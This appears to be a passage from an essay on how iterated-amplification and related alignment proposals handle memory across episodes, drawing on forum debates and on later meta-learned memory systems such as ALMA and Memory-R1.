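Christiano and colleagues describe no memory that X carries from one puzzle to the next. They stored transcripts of H's decisions, but only as training data for the model that imitates H. The closest thing to a memory is X's encoding of a puzzle's data, which X computes once and reuses for every question and subquestion about that puzzle. This shortcut made training about ten times faster. Training shapes the encoding through the answers, much as it shapes an ALBA agent's internal state within an episode, so nobody chooses what the encoding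 retains.

Remembering anything else would also have done little to help X solve the puzzles. Knowing where 32 shuffles take the number 5 helps in finding where 64 shuffles take it, but that fact is useless once the shuffling rule changes. The experiments therefore support the general idea of bootstrapping but don't test Taylor's concern about long-term memory.

A problem like hers appears in the list of simplifications at the end of the experiments. X has to train on a range of questions broad enough to include every subquestion that H might ask. That range also determines how X divides its limited capacity, so Christiano and colleagues say the designer must choose it carefully. In the experiments, a suitable range was available from the start.

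By choosing the practice questions, the designer chooses what the system remembers. The designer has to predict which kinds of question will matter, but that is easier than predicting which particular lemma will matter. But as in ALBA, the weights are unlikely to keep a result that the system will need only once.

### Scoring a note or writing it

In 2018, X learned by prediction, but Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximize a reward function learned from the amplified overseer. The choice between these methods matters a lot for memory.

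When iterated amplification trains an agent with a reward, Taylor's premises carry over almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the aim as finding the answer that gets the most approval from the amplified overseer. If the question is "What should I write down before this episode ends?", the overseer has to rate possible notes. One forum commenter pointed out that an agent trained this way maximizes only its immediate rating, whereas reinforcement learners usually maximize the sum of rewards over time. The rating must therefore include the note's later value.

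Richard Ngo made a broader version of this point in a 2020 exchange with Evan Hubinger, another researcher who worked on these schemes. Ngo argued that if an agent cares only about immediate approval, its supervisor has to predict the long-term effects of its actions for the agent to compete with others trained on those effects. Saving information is an especially clear case because almost all of a note's effects are long-term.

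With imitation, nobody has to score a note. Suppose each amplified overseer consists of one person and two copies of the latest agent, and the first agent of all contributes nothing. After one round the agent imitates one person, after two rounds three people, and after n rounds

2ⁿ − 1

people. After ten rounds that is 1,023 people, and if the copying is good, the agent writes whatever notes this group would write.

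But the group still has to know what to write. In Taylor's lemma example, giving demonstrations can be harder than giving scores, because the overseer has to come up with a promising lemma instead of recognizing one the agent proposes. People often see the value of an idea they wouldn't have had. Imitation does have a safety advantage, since the agent isn't searching for notes the overseer will overrate. The commenter who gave the example with two copies thought the imitating version was safe and the version with rewards was unsafe.

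Christiano and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people can solve problems by dividing them up, later moved from imitation towards approval, according to a forum commenter who had corresponded with Christiano about it. Christiano saw a big problem with imitation when the amplified overseer becomes too capable for the model in training to copy. An overseer might pick its ten lemmas after weeks of work that a small network can't reproduce, and a poor imitation of that work could be of little use. Training with a reward can at least steer the network towards the best choice it can make, but it again requires somebody to score the notes.

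### A broken vase

In 2018 Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked how an amplified overseer could learn from its mistakes. He gave the example of a customer sending back a badly translated sentence. A neural network can calculate which of its parameters to adjust in response. But an amplified overseer is a huge tree of small questions and answers, and nobody in the tree sees more than a little of it. Dai saw no obvious way to find the part responsible for the error.

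William Saunders, who posts as William_S, suggested keeping the overseer's background knowledge in a database that people can read. Suppose the overseer doesn't know that vases are breakable. Someone in the tree looks up "vase", finds nothing, and carries on, and the vase breaks. After someone complains, the overseer works out that one more fact would have led to a better decision, and adds it to the database. The next time someone looks up "vase", they find the entry, and the system handles the vase carefully.

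The hard step is working out which fact was missing. Saunders proposed working backwards from the answer the tree should have given, asking at each question how its subanswers should have differed. He thought one pass might take about as long as the original computation. Dai objected that several changes could often explain the same mistake. For example, when a sentence has two readings and the system picks the wrong one, two large subtrees have each estimated how likely one reading is, and the error could be anywhere in either.

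Christiano didn't expect to trace errors in this way. He would either add the experience to a stored dataset or use amplification to decide how to update a small summary of it, and then rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from the data. Saunders replied that storing everything only postpones the work. If the dataset has 10,000 experiences and a decision involves a million small questions, checking every experience for every question takes ten billion comparisons. A summary avoids that, but somebody has to decide what goes in it.

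This is close to Taylor's problem but easier, because the vase has already broken and the overseer knows that the fact matters without having to forecast its value. A missing lemma may never produce such a signal. The system takes longer over a proof or gives up on it, and nobody notices that a result from 200 episodes ago would have helped. The example also differs from Taylor's problem because "vases break" is an observation, and she was worried about the results of computations.

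Christiano accepted that amplification has to use some patterns that nobody understands. His example was a sealed box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates, where at some point one can only guess and check. For such cases he wanted a separate argument that a rule with no visible inner structure is safe to use. A memory that works for no reason anyone can identify would need the same kind of argument.

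### Ten-minute scientists

The question of what short-lived agents can pass on came up more directly in a debate with MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he doubted that many agents of modest ability could together produce a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of a smarter AI that none of them understood.

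A commenter on the post considered how short the agents' lives could be. He thought 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year. A new arrival might need a day or two to learn what the others had found and would have the rest of the week to add to it. But he thought even ten million ten-minute shifts couldn't replace one scientist for a forty-hour week, which is only 240 such shifts long. Nobody can absorb a research field in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have to exist in the arrangement of workers rather than in any one worker's head. He called such workers "human transistors" and thought their collective reasoning was unsafe.

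Another commenter described the difficulty in terms of "wide" state. Some methods require passing on very little. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table, so a stranger could take over at any step. Creative research seemed different to him, because a scientist remembers the current idea as well as the failed ones and why they looked promising. He could imagine each new scientist spending the whole week reading and then leaving.

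Christiano answered that no single agent has to hold the whole state. For example, if a theory is the only one that satisfies constraints A and B, one person can represent A, another can represent B, and a third can reason about the theory by asking them questions. He called it an open question whether this works in general. He asked for examples of knowledge that couldn't be spread across people this way, and argued that anything people can formalize, such as calculus, can be spread this way.

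He also pointed out that the amplified system doesn't have to be efficient, because only the distilled agent has to compete with other AI. If one branch of the tree needs a result that another branch worked out, it can run that whole branch again. This answers part of Taylor's objection, because a system that can recompute a result doesn't need to store it. If a thousand branches each spent an hour proving the same lemma, the only loss would be 999 hours of hypothetical work.

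Nobody does the labour of running the full tree. During training, the system runs one level of it, and the latest agent answers the subquestions from what it has learned. So recomputing a result takes little work only if the agent can learn to produce it quickly. Christiano made this point when Dai raised the case of predicting a molecule's properties by simulating its quantum mechanics. He said the full tree would manage it easily, but with distillation in between, many branches would get stuck on questions that the agent can't learn to answer. It seems the agent also couldn't learn to produce a proof that takes 40 hours and has no shortcut. The system would have to save the proof, and somebody would have to see in advance that it was worth 40 hours.

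Christiano expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could break hard technical tasks into tiny pieces. When a reader asked two years later whether they existed, he answered "I think not" and said that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

Ought's relay programming experiments come close to the situation the commenters imagined. Programmers took short turns at a problem, so each had to rely on what earlier participants had written down. If a relay succeeds, it shows that people can hand over an unfinished task through notes. It is weaker evidence about Taylor's harder case, because every programmer knows which problem the notes are for, and the next reader is another programmer who thinks in much the same way.

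### Asking people for a prior

Taylor had compared choosing what to compute with choosing a good prior. Christiano's 2020 essay *Learning the prior* also dealt with priors, but for a different purpose. He wanted an AI to make predictions about new kinds of cases using the assumptions people would make, rather than those that happen to be built into a neural network.

He proposes searching for a body of written background knowledge, Z. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how well Z would have let them predict the data. The search looks for the Z that does best on both judgments combined, and a model then uses it to predict the new cases as people would. Z may be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or a similar method to judge it.

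That fits Taylor's remark that those who favour indirect methods probably despair of specifying a good prior directly. It also gives people a way to select knowledge without foreseeing each use of it, because the data they already have help show which background beliefs are good. But it selects among beliefs that someone has already proposed. It doesn't give them a way to choose which of 1,000 unproved lemmas to spend ten hours on when no data yet depend on any of them.

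### Agents that learn what to store

By 2026 researchers could have a program search for a good memory design instead of asking people to create one. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) describes a system that does this, called ALMA (unrelated to ALBA). In ALMA, one AI agent writes code for a memory, including what to record and how to look it up. Other agents then try tasks with that memory, and their results guide the search for better designs.

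With one language model, agents using the memories that ALMA found succeeded at 12.3% of tasks, against 8.6% with the best memory designed by people. That is a gain of 3.7 percentage points, or over 40% more successes. With another model, the success rate was 53.9% against 48.6%, a gain of 5.3 points, or about 11% more successes.

This counts against the idea that someone has to understand an AI well before deciding what it should store. The search, a form of what Taylor called learning to learn, needed only a way to tell whether the tasks went better. Her point about horizons still applies, because a design that only starts to help after 100,000 episodes won't stand out in a test of a few hundred.

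The designs also worked when the researchers moved them from one model to another. This is some evidence that language models don't fall under Taylor's worst case, in which each architecture needs different information. But language models all read and write the same human languages, so their notes are more like Taylor's books than like memories in a private mental language. A memory made of unlabelled numbers might transfer much less well.

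Reinforcement learning can also train note-taking itself. In Memory-R1, a system from 2025, one agent adds, revises and deletes entries in a store, and another uses the store to answer questions. The first agent is rewarded when the answers are correct, so nobody has to rate an entry or forecast its value when the agent writes it.

Both systems avoid the forecast because their designers reward success at the task and let an agent's current choices affect its later reward. ALBA ruled this out between episodes. An aligned version could be trained the same way, with an overseer's judgement of the final results as the reward, but the overseer would have to check separately whether the memory also held things the users would object to.
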